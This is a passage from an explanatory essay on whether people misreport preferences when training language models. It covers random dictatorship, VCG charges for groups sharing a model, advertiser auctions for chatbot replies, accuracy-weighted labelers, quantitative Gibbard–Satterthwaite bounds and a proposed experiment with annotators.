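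The loss in the table shows what share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss the random dictatorship gives up. The prediction column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices not used to estimate them. For the kidney and trolley data, the researchers checked this on a sample of people. The average majority is calculated from the average margin they report.

| What people chose between | People and choices | Correct predictions | Average majority | Loss |
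|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kidney patients, described by five features such as years spent waiting | About 400 choices each | 87.8% | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Two language-model answers, reduced to 15 features | 2,387 people from five countries, at least 20 choices each | 74.5% | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food, described by seven features such as distance and poverty | 19 people, 45 choices each | 79.5% | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
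| Two groups in a trolley problem, made up of 20 types of character | People with 100 to 500 choices each | 60.1% | About 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited. They are far from the worst case, but losing two fifths of the possible benefit is still substantial. The figure for trolley problems is also the least reliable, because the estimated weights predicted only 60% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the weights probably make people look more different than they are, which would overstate the loss.

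The loss was smaller where majorities were larger, because a random dictatorship picks the majority's answer with a probability equal to the majority's share. With a split of 83 to 17, it picks that answer 83% of the time, which is 66% of the way from a coin toss to certainty. If every kidney question had mattered equally and the majority had always been right, the loss would have been 34%. The actual loss was less than half of that, so people must have agreed more on the questions where more was at stake. The same calculation shows this pattern in the other three datasets. The pattern is the opposite of the worst case, in which a mild majority overrules a few people who care intensely.

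People who agree about which features are good may still disagree about decisions. Two people who both want to help poor neighbourhoods and keep journeys short, for example, can disagree about a recipient who is poorer but further away. In the food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature was good or bad but differed in how much weight they gave it. In the language-model data, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad, yet the loss was smaller than in the food data.

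The incentive guarantees assume that utilities are weighted sums of the features, so Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a more flexible formula that added the square of each feature. It clearly improved predictions only for kidney patients. Even there, using weighted sums would have reduced welfare by only about 1%, and in the other datasets by at most 4%. The simple formula therefore seems adequate for measuring welfare here, but they did not examine whether someone could gain by lying in a way that exploits the difference between the two formulas.

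### Who loses, and whether people would have lied

The averages don't show that some people would have been better off with a coin toss. In the language-model data, this was true of some annotators under a random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the system that maximized total welfare, so strategyproofness alone cannot explain the harm. When the researchers modelled people as choosing decisively, the random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other two in all four datasets.

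Wojtowicz and colleagues propose preventing such harm by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, and maximizing total welfare subject to that limit. In the language-model data this protected everyone but lowered total welfare, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate. But a floor can give people a new reason to lie. Suppose someone loses 1 if the system follows the majority on one query and gains 2 if it follows the majority on another that is equally common. She is better off overall, so the floor does not affect her. If she hides the gain, she appears to be harmed, and the system must stop following the majority on the first query.

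The four datasets do not show how often people would lie, because most participants had little reason to. People who answered trolley problems online would not be affected by the result. The 19 people in the food study are a possible exception, since they were stakeholders in the programme whose donations the algorithm would distribute. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not discuss whether any participants had a motive to misreport.

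The losses in the table therefore measure how much worse a strategyproof rule does than an ideal system that learns everyone's true weights. A fairer comparison would be with a manipulable system after people have adapted to it, but the study did not measure how such a system performs. The two comparisons could give very different results. Suppose a system adds up the strengths people report on a single query, with a cap of 1,000 on each report. If all 100 people in the earlier example report the maximum, the one person who would actually gain 1,000 from A counts for no more than anyone else, and the system chooses B, as a majority vote would.

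## The view that people should pay for their influence

Voting removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel. Between 1961 and 1973, the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the ideas behind another solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. People report how much each option is worth to them in money, the system chooses the option with the highest total, and each person pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

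The simplest case is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the highest competing bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins the item for 7, a gain of 3. A bid of 12 has the same result, and a bid of 5 loses the item. If the competing bid were 11, the bidder could win only by paying 11 for something worth 10.

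### How the charge works

Suppose Ann values option a at 5, Bob values option b at 3 and Cy values option b at 1. Each values the other option at zero. If everyone reports honestly, option a wins by 5 to 4. Without Ann, the system would have chosen option b, which is worth 4 to Bob and Cy together, so Ann pays 4 and is still 1 better off. Bob and Cy pay nothing, because option a would still have won if either of them had been absent.

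If Bob claims that b is worth 7 to him, b wins by 8 to 5. Without him, a would have won by 5 to 1. His report leaves Ann worse off by 5 and Cy better off by 1, so he pays the difference of 4. Since b is really worth only 3 to him, he would have been better off telling the truth.

In general, let *r*ⱼ(*x*) be what person *j* reports option *x* to be worth, and let *x*\* be the option with the highest reported total. Person *i* pays

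$$\max_x \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x^*)$$

The first sum is the best the others could have done without person *i*, who cannot influence it. If *v*ᵢ is what the options are really worth to person *i*, their payoff after the charge is therefore

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(x^*) - \text{a fixed amount}$$

If a person reports honestly, the system chooses the option that maximizes their payoff after the charge. The charge makes each person bear everyone else's losses as well as their own, which in effect restores the shared payoff that kept a single principal honest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that researchers who train teams of cooperating agents use the same formula to make learning less noisy, by rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the team.

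With charges, the thermostat controller could safely use the average. If squared distance again measures discomfort, now in units of money, the person who wants 25 degrees would bear a total cost of 24 by reporting honestly, made up of 16 in discomfort and a charge of 8. Reporting 37 would remove the discomfort but raise the charge to 72.

Unlike a vote, the mechanism also takes account of a few people who care a great deal. In the earlier example with 100 people, the one who would gain 1,000 from answer A gets it and pays 99, the total that the others lose. If she would gain only 1 but claimed 1,000, she would still pay 99.

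### Why Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order. With payments, an outcome includes both the decision and what each person pays. VCG works only if everyone prefers to pay less for the same decision, and if a unit of money is worth the same to a given person whatever the decision and however much they have already paid. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear.

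Without this condition, people may again have no strategy that is always best. Suppose there is a third option, c, and Ann values a at 5, c at 3 and b at 0. She has savings of 2 and must borrow anything more on bad terms, so each unit she borrows costs her as much as two units of savings. The others' reports set the price Ann would pay for each option if the system chose it.

| Price of a | Price of c | Ann's payoff from a | Ann's payoff from c |
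|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The gap between the prices of *a* and *c* is 1.5 in both rows, and the system chooses *a* over *c* if the gap between the values Ann reports for them is larger than that. She needs to report a gap above 1.5 to get *a* in the first row and below 1.5 to get *c* in the second. No single report does both, so her best report depends on what the others report.

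### Charging groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that trains one language model for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialties. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores answers according to its preferences. The company trains the model to maximize the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

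They prove that, without charges, a group can gain by misreporting its preferences in most circumstances. For example, a group that values every answer, but some more than others, can gain by understating how much it likes its least favourite, whatever the other groups report.

Their solution is a VCG charge that also includes any change in the penalty. Each group then does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. They also prove that, for common types of penalty, any other charge that makes honesty the best strategy can differ from this one only by an amount the group cannot influence. The method works only when welfare is a sum, so it does not extend to MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off person.

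Calculating the exact charges takes a lot of computation, because the company must find out what model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. To save computation, the company can instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, but then honesty is no longer guaranteed to be each group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early keeps that guarantee, but the company may end up paying some groups.

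Sun and colleagues tested the charges on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. To save computation, the researchers chose among blends of models they had already trained. They had a group lie by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much it differed from the other group. Each lie benefited the group that told it only when there were no charges. The proof already guaranteed that lying would not help under the charges, so the experiment mainly shows that simple lies can work on a real language model.

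### Charging labelers

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) would charge the people who label the data. Each labeler gives every answer a probability instead of picking one answer. In their example, one labeler gives two answers 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others give 0.2 and 0.8. The system takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales these two numbers to add up to 1. Honest reports produce 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeler instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is exactly that labeler's true 0.6 and 0.4, however many people disagree.

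Park and colleagues propose charging each labeler for moving the result further from what the others want. They prove that reporting honestly is then each labeler's best strategy and that the result maximizes social welfare. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or AI companies could impose it through negative payments to labelers. Their experiments tested other parts of the paper, such as learning separate reward models for individual labelers, but not the charges.

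The proof assumes that the same distance between the result and a person's opinion costs everyone the same amount of money. This ignores differences in how much people care, which are a main reason for using money. Suppose the person who wants 25 degrees minds each unit of squared distance ten times as much as the others do, but people can report only a temperature to the controller. If this person reports 25, their discomfort and charge add up to 168. Reporting 34 brings the room to 24 degrees and lowers that total to 60, so they lie despite the charge. The lie also helps the group, because 24 is the best temperature once we count that person's discomfort in full.

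### Charging advertisers

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) studies advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's replies. In one example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and a company that sells lessons and one that sells instruments both want a mention. VCG requires the system to find the best reply or mix of replies, which is impractical because there are so many possible replies. If the system uses an approximation instead, honesty may no longer be an advertiser's best strategy.

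Their mechanism, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of candidate replies. Each advertiser reports how much it values each candidate, and the system draws one reply at random. The aim is to give each reply the same probability as if RLHF had trained the chatbot with the advertisers' total reported value as the score. A number τ sets how closely the chatbot keeps to its ordinary behaviour. With a limited number of candidates, MOSAIC only approximates these probabilities. But its lottery is exactly optimal for the candidates it has, if the goal includes a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. A charge like Sun and colleagues' therefore makes honesty the best strategy however few candidates there are.

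MOSAIC cannot guarantee that every advertiser benefits from taking part, since a reply can promote a competitor or make the advertiser look bad. It does guarantee that advertisers do not lose on average if no candidate reply has negative value to them. Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, 25 times each, with two simulated advertisers. With 20 candidate replies, the results were almost as good as their estimate of the ideal, and the advertisers gained on average even after paying.

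An earlier design auctioned each word or part of a word separately. Soumalias and colleagues point out that an advertiser could pay for most of a sentence recommending cheap flights, then lose the auction for the word that names its brand. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) auctions longer segments, and admits an advertisement only if it adds to a measure of welfare that also counts ordinary content. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the language model to balance the value to advertisers against the user's experience, but its incentive guarantees hold only approximately.

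Most of these systems need people to give a numerical value for what they want, which can be harder than comparing two options. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts VCG to use comparisons, though for allocating resources rather than training language models.

### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing. They propose giving more influence to labelers who turn out to be accurate. In each round, labelers report the probability that one answer is better than another. The system later observes which answer customers prefer, recorded as 1 or 0, and updates each labeler's weight:

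$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,\big(1 - s\,(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\big)$$

where *s* sets how quickly weights fall. If there are several pairs in a round, the system averages the squared errors. A labeler who believes that the first answer has a 70% chance of winning expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, but 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1. Honesty therefore preserves more of her influence.

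Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the system's average error approaches that of the best single labeler. Simply averaging the reports does not generally achieve this. They checked the result with simulated labelers with randomly generated preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a similar problem on platforms such as the navigation app Waze, where workers may misreport to gain long-term influence or payment.

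This approach works for questions that have a right answer, but when people want different things, it rewards them for predicting what customers will choose. With the college admissions chatbot, a labeler who honestly reported preferring replies that mention Pell Grants would lose influence, because most customers prefer replies that don't. She could keep her influence by reporting the majority's preference instead of her own.

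Hao and Duan also assume that labelers want as much weight as possible over time, regardless of how they use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that labelers care about how the final model behaves. Someone who cares about a single topic could build up weight by answering other questions accurately, then lie about that topic once their answers count for more.

Other methods pay labelers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them immediately. For example, a company might pay two labelers whenever their answers match. This can encourage honesty from people who don't care how the model turns out, but someone who does care will still lie if the influence is worth more to her than the payment. Paying for matching answers could also encourage people with unusual preferences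 to hide them.

### Unequal wealth, collusion and people who do not pay

VCG charges can make people's reports accurate, but the decision can still be unfair. VCG measures how much people care by how much they would pay, which is a poor measure when some people are much richer than others. Suppose Ann would pay 5 for a, Bob and Cy would together pay 4 for b, and a unit of money matters twice as much to Bob and Cy as it does to Ann. In terms of wellbeing, b is then worth 8 to them and a is worth 5 to her, but the system still chooses a, even if everyone reports honestly.

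Groups can also avoid the charges. If Bob and Cy each claim that b is worth 6, it wins by 12 to 5. It would still have won if either one had reported nothing, so neither pays anything. Ann loses an option worth 5 to her, and Bob and Cy gain one worth 4 to them. Neither man has a reason to break the agreement, since he can't do better by changing his own report. Bob could even do this alone by opening two accounts and claiming 6 from each, so VCG is not false-name-proof, even though it is strategyproof.

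Sharing the payments among the participants can also give them a reason to misreport. If the system split Ann's payment between Bob and Cy, Bob could raise his reported value from 3 to 3.9. Option a would still win, but Ann would pay 4.9 instead of 4, and Bob would receive 2.45 instead of 2. A company can avoid this by keeping the money, but it then profits from disagreement among the people it serves.

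Most people who help train language models do not pay for their influence. Professional annotators expect to be paid for their labels, and ordinary users usually volunteer theirs. As Cai and Li (2025) explain in *Users as Annotators*, ChatGPT sometimes asks users which of two replies is better, but users have no incentive or obligation to answer carefully. Charging them would probably lead many to stop answering. Cai and Li instead estimate each user's attentiveness from how often that user prefers replies from the stronger of two models, and discard labels from inattentive users. This can filter out careless answers, but someone who lies about only a few topics could still appear attentive.

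The best reply to these objections is that charges suit companies that already pay for influence. A company mostly wants profit, so the amount it will pay is a reasonable measure of what it has at stake. Companies are also easier to identify than anonymous users, and competition law often forbids bidders to collude. Online advertising already works largely through auctions, and Soumalias and colleagues note that advertising brought Meta more than 97% of its revenue in 2023. The hospitals in Sun and colleagues' example would have to divide the training costs anyway.

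Even then, the charges give only the bidders a reason to be honest, and the people who read a chatbot's replies do not bid in MOSAIC. Their interests count only through τ, and the company that sets τ also collects the advertisers' payments.

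## The view that misreporting matters little in practice

Every remedy so far has drawbacks. A developer has little reason to accept them if people rarely misreport, or if their lies barely change the result.

Hardly anyone seems to have defended this view at length for AI systems. The clearest statement is a passing remark in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024), which calls strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many possible answers and the result is a set of scores rather than a single winner. Dai and Fleisig also suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic evaluators.

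### Why annotators might be honest

Paid annotators often work under instructions that leave little room for their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how DeepMind researchers asked annotators whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. An annotator who would welcome financial advice can still see that an answer contains some. Companies can also check the work. Two common methods, according to Cai and Li, are including questions with known answers and asking the same question twice. An annotator who lied to change the model would therefore risk losing paid work, and might never use the model anyway.

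This defence is weaker when the developer wants people's own judgement. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The researchers did not filter workers by their agreement with others, and banned only a few for very poor data. A worker with strong views about what is harmful could therefore have exaggerated them without breaking any instruction. Filtering by agreement would catch some exaggeration, but it would also remove honest people with unusual views. Like paying for matching answers, it would encourage others to hide such views.

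A second argument is that people know too little to lie well. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether language models vote tactically when shown every other ballot, and acknowledges that real voters rarely have this information. But not knowing other people's choices does not deter labelers in pooled RLHF from feigning certainty. Doubters can reply that labelers often have little to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the gap between pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive.

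Some theoretical work also supports this view. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who shape a model over a long series of rounds and proves that neither can improve the eventual result by misreporting, whatever the other reports. The proof assumes that there are only two parties and that they care only about the eventual result, so it does not cover a crowd of labelers who will use next month's model.

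### How people treat a music player that learns

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they know that a recommender learns from it. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip the songs. The player picked every song at random, regardless of what the listener did.

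The researchers told half of the participants that the player would recommend new music to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about the weighting. The table shows the average differences in what people did.

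| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about likes, compared with no information | 2.9 more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told about listening time, compared with no information | 3.0 fewer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Promised personal recommendations, compared with told about the general population | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | 6.9 more |

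People who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who heard about listening time. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that cannot easily explain the whole result, because people who heard about listening time cut back on likes, which their instructions did not mention. People over 35 adapted as well as younger ones. The promise of recommendations led to 4.7 more ratings from people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 more from everyone else, perhaps because frequent users had more to gain.

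These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people ignore how a system learns. They are weaker evidence of misreporting, because someone can rate more songs and still rate them all sincerely. The recommendations would serve only the listener who gave the ratings, so nobody had a reason to mislead the player at someone else's expense. The participants most like RLHF annotators were those whose data would describe the general population. They rated fewer songs, as the doubters would expect of people with little at stake. However, Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that this group responded less to information about what the algorithm tracked, and suggest that people may have learned these habits on real platforms.

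Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clear strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report some.

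One participant marked a song they hated as liked because they wanted more punk music. The rating misrepresented their opinion of the song but helped the recommender serve them, so it resembles teaching. Another gives likes to videos they dislike, and dislikes to videos they enjoy, to stop YouTube from learning their tastes. Others open separate accounts or browse privately. One person found that "it's easier to be honest about something than not". People do send false signals to learning systems without any training in game theory, but these examples do not show that they would do it to overrule other people.

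### Tactical votes for small sums of money

Voting experiments do involve competing interests, and they also let researchers see exactly which participants vote against their own preferences. Researchers can assign those preferences by paying participants according to who wins, whereas in a real election they have to estimate what voters truly want.

*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) uses data from an experiment in which 595 people each voted in up to 20 elections with three candidates. They saw an unreliable poll before each vote. They earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing otherwise. The elections fell into six types, according to how the poll ranked the candidates. Voting for the second choice could increase a person's earnings only in the two types where the favourite came last in the poll.

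If all six types had been equally common, someone who lied at every opportunity would still have voted honestly two thirds of the time. A high share of honest votes therefore doesn't show that most voters would refuse to lie. Similarly, if a developer found few false labels in a dataset, the annotators may have been honest, or they may seldom have had anything to gain by lying.

### How often a random lie succeeds

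The situation in which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a profitable lie might be so rare that nobody ever meets it. Later mathematicians asked how rare it can be. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan imagine that all voters' true rankings are random, with every ranking equally likely. One voter then replaces their ballot with another random ranking. Let *M*ᵢ be the chance that this gets voter *i* a winner they prefer. For any rule that treats the three options alike,

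$$M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_n \ge C\,\varepsilon^2$$

where *C* is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters, *n*. The number ε measures how far the rule is from being strategyproof for a bad reason. To turn the rule into a dictatorship, or into one where only two options can win, someone would have to change the winner in at least a share ε of all possible elections.

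The theorem guarantees a minimum for the sum over all voters, so the guaranteed average per voter is *C*ε²/*n*, which shrinks as the electorate grows. If a rule favours some options over others, the guarantee is ε⁶ times a constant that Friedgut and colleagues describe as extremely low.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of options, *k*, and to rules that favour some of them. They measure ε as the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule. The chance that at least one voter has a profitable lie is then at least

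$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67}\, k^{166}}$$

With ten voters, three options and an ε of 0.1, the newer formula guarantees only about a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of a profitable lie. The original theorem gives a much better guarantee. Ten voters can rank three options in about 60 million ways, and at least one of those combinations must allow a profitable lie, so the chance is at least 1 in 60 million. The newer formula gives the better guarantee only from about 400 voters, where both guarantees are below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

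The formula matters because of how it changes with the number of voters. The simple guarantee shrinks exponentially as voters are added, so it does not rule out a good rule that makes profitable lies vanish that quickly. Mossel and Rácz proved that no rule far from being strategyproof can make them vanish exponentially fast. They did not try to find the best numbers for the formula, and they believe their method could not produce them.

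A tiny lower limit on the chance that a voter can gain by lying does not show that misreporting matters little, because the true chance may be far higher. Showing that requires an upper limit, and Friedgut and colleagues give one for plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. The share of cases in which a given voter can gain by lying is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Increasing the electorate a hundredfold therefore cuts this limit by a factor of ten.

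These theorems do not support Dai and Fleisig's suggestion that manipulation is less of a concern when there are many options. The lower limits do fall as *k* grows, but Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), who proved an earlier version for four or more options in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, suspected that the fall might come from their method. They thought the true limit might even rise for rules that treat the options alike. In RLHF, a labeler also does not have to influence each answer separately, because a few labels that exaggerate her taste for humour can raise the score of every funny answer, including answers that nobody has compared.

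These results do not show how often real people would gain by lying. Real rankings are not random, and Friedgut and colleagues point out that for any rule there is some pattern of preferences under which nobody can ever gain by lying. Isaksson and colleagues left other patterns as an open problem. Majorities were large in the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, so close contests may be less common than the theorems assume. However, a real liar would choose the best false ballot instead of a random one, which can make success up to six times as likely when there are three options. A few voters could also have most of the opportunities to gain, which an average would hide. Finally, the theorems count situations in which a lie would work, even if the person would not notice it or be willing to tell it.

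*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a more practical approach from auction design. Designers use realistic data to search for the false report that would benefit each participant most, and try to keep the average gain small. A small gain could show that misreporting matters little in a particular system, since a rule can fail in the worst case and still work well on realistic data. But the search may miss the most beneficial false report, which makes the system look safer than it is. The survey also warns that a rule tested this way can fail badly once people adapt to it.

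### Large crowds and organised groups

The thermostat example shows why people in a large group have less incentive to misreport. Suppose the room holds 300 people instead of three, with 100 who want 18 degrees, 100 who want 20 and 100 who want 25. The average of honest reports is still 21. For one of the people who want 25 to raise the average to 25 alone, that person would have to report 1,225 degrees. If the dial stops at 40, that person can raise the temperature by at most a twentieth of a degree.

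If all 100 people who want 25 report 37 instead, the room reaches exactly 25, as it did when one person in three told the same lie. A group's influence on an average depends on its share of the crowd, not the crowd's size. The group may not need to organise, because under averaging each member can work out separately that a higher report helps, and their exaggerations add up.

Under other rules, people who lie without coordinating can thwart each other. *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules* (Grandi, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which four people vote for four different options, and a fixed tie-breaking order makes option w win. Two of the voters like w least, and each ranks the other's favourite second. Either could defeat w by switching to their second choice while the other stays put. If both switch, they swap votes, so the four-way tie remains and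 w still wins. They could avoid this by agreeing that only one of them will switch.

Voters who coordinate can also change results that none of them could change alone. Suppose 45 people vote for a, 35 for b and 20 for c, and everyone who votes for c prefers b to a. No single supporter of c can change the result by switching to b, but if eleven of them switch, b wins by 46 to 45. Grandi and colleagues note that a voter who cannot change an election alone may still vote tactically in the hope that like-minded people will do the same.

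In RLHF, the number of annotators who directly influence a model's answers on a given subject may be much smaller than the total. As Dai and Fleisig point out, each evaluator sees only a small part of the material, and only a few evaluators see each item. Suppose a company employs 10,000 annotators, but only 20 of them label answers about a particular border dispute, each supplying a twentieth of the labels. If one of them prefers one side's account 60% of the time but reports preferring it every time, a model that samples in proportion to the labels will give that account 2 percentage points more often. If five of them do this, the increase is 10 points. Labels on related subjects would dilute the effect, but shifting the model's answers would not require thousands of people.

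Quality checks may work less well against groups than against individuals. A filter that removes annotators who disagree with their colleagues can catch one who exaggerates. But if 12 of 20 annotators exaggerate in the same direction, they become the majority, and the filter may remove honest annotators instead. A developer would struggle to tell from the labels whether the 12 had coordinated or shared a strong opinion.

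The pranksters who targeted Tay showed how quickly strangers can organise through a public forum, although some of them may have wanted only to break the chatbot. A group of saboteurs can have as much influence as a group that wants the model to reflect its preferences. But a rule that rewards honesty gives saboteurs no reason to stop, whether they act alone or together.

### An experiment with annotators

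None of these studies measures whether the annotators of a deployed language model misreport to steer it. Methods for cleaning the data cannot answer the question if they leave strategic people out of their models. When Cai and Li estimate attentiveness, for example, they assume that a user picks the first of two models' answers with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + a\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *p* is the share of the population that prefers it, and *a* runs from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If most people prefer the first model and a user consistently chooses the second, the best fit is an *a* of 0. The method would treat a determined liar, or an honest person with unusual tastes, as someone who was tossing a coin.

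*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) cites a preprint by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Partisan by proxy*, subtitled "ingroup favoritism biases how humans train and interact with AI". Favouritism is not necessarily strategic, since someone may sincerely prefer answers that flatter their own side.

To separate strategic misreporting from sincere preference, researchers could recruit people who will use the same kind of assistant for several weeks but disagree about how it should answer. Each person would first compare pairs of answers to train an assistant that only they will use, which gives them no reason to mislead it. Participants would then compare a second set of pairs, many of them repeated from the first. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen group that these comparisons will train another private assistant, and tell the rest that theirs will train one shared with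 people who disagree with them. The researchers would have to train the assistants as promised, so that participants had something to gain.

If people merely take more care when their labels matter, both groups should become more consistent. People who misreport strategically should change their labels more when the assistant is shared, especially on pairs where they expect others to disagree. Some might exaggerate by choosing their favourite more consistently, and others might choose answers they had rejected in private. Including a few pairs where one answer is useless to everyone would help identify saboteurs.

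The researchers could also vary how the shared assistant uses the labels, and explain the rule to participants in plain words. If people exaggerated when the system pooled their labels but not when it followed the majority on each pair, the incentive would be the likely cause. The researchers could compare groups of 5, 50 and 500 people to test the doubters' claim that individuals stop trying to influence the result when the group is large. Letting some participants in the largest groups talk to each other first would show whether the claim holds when people can organise.
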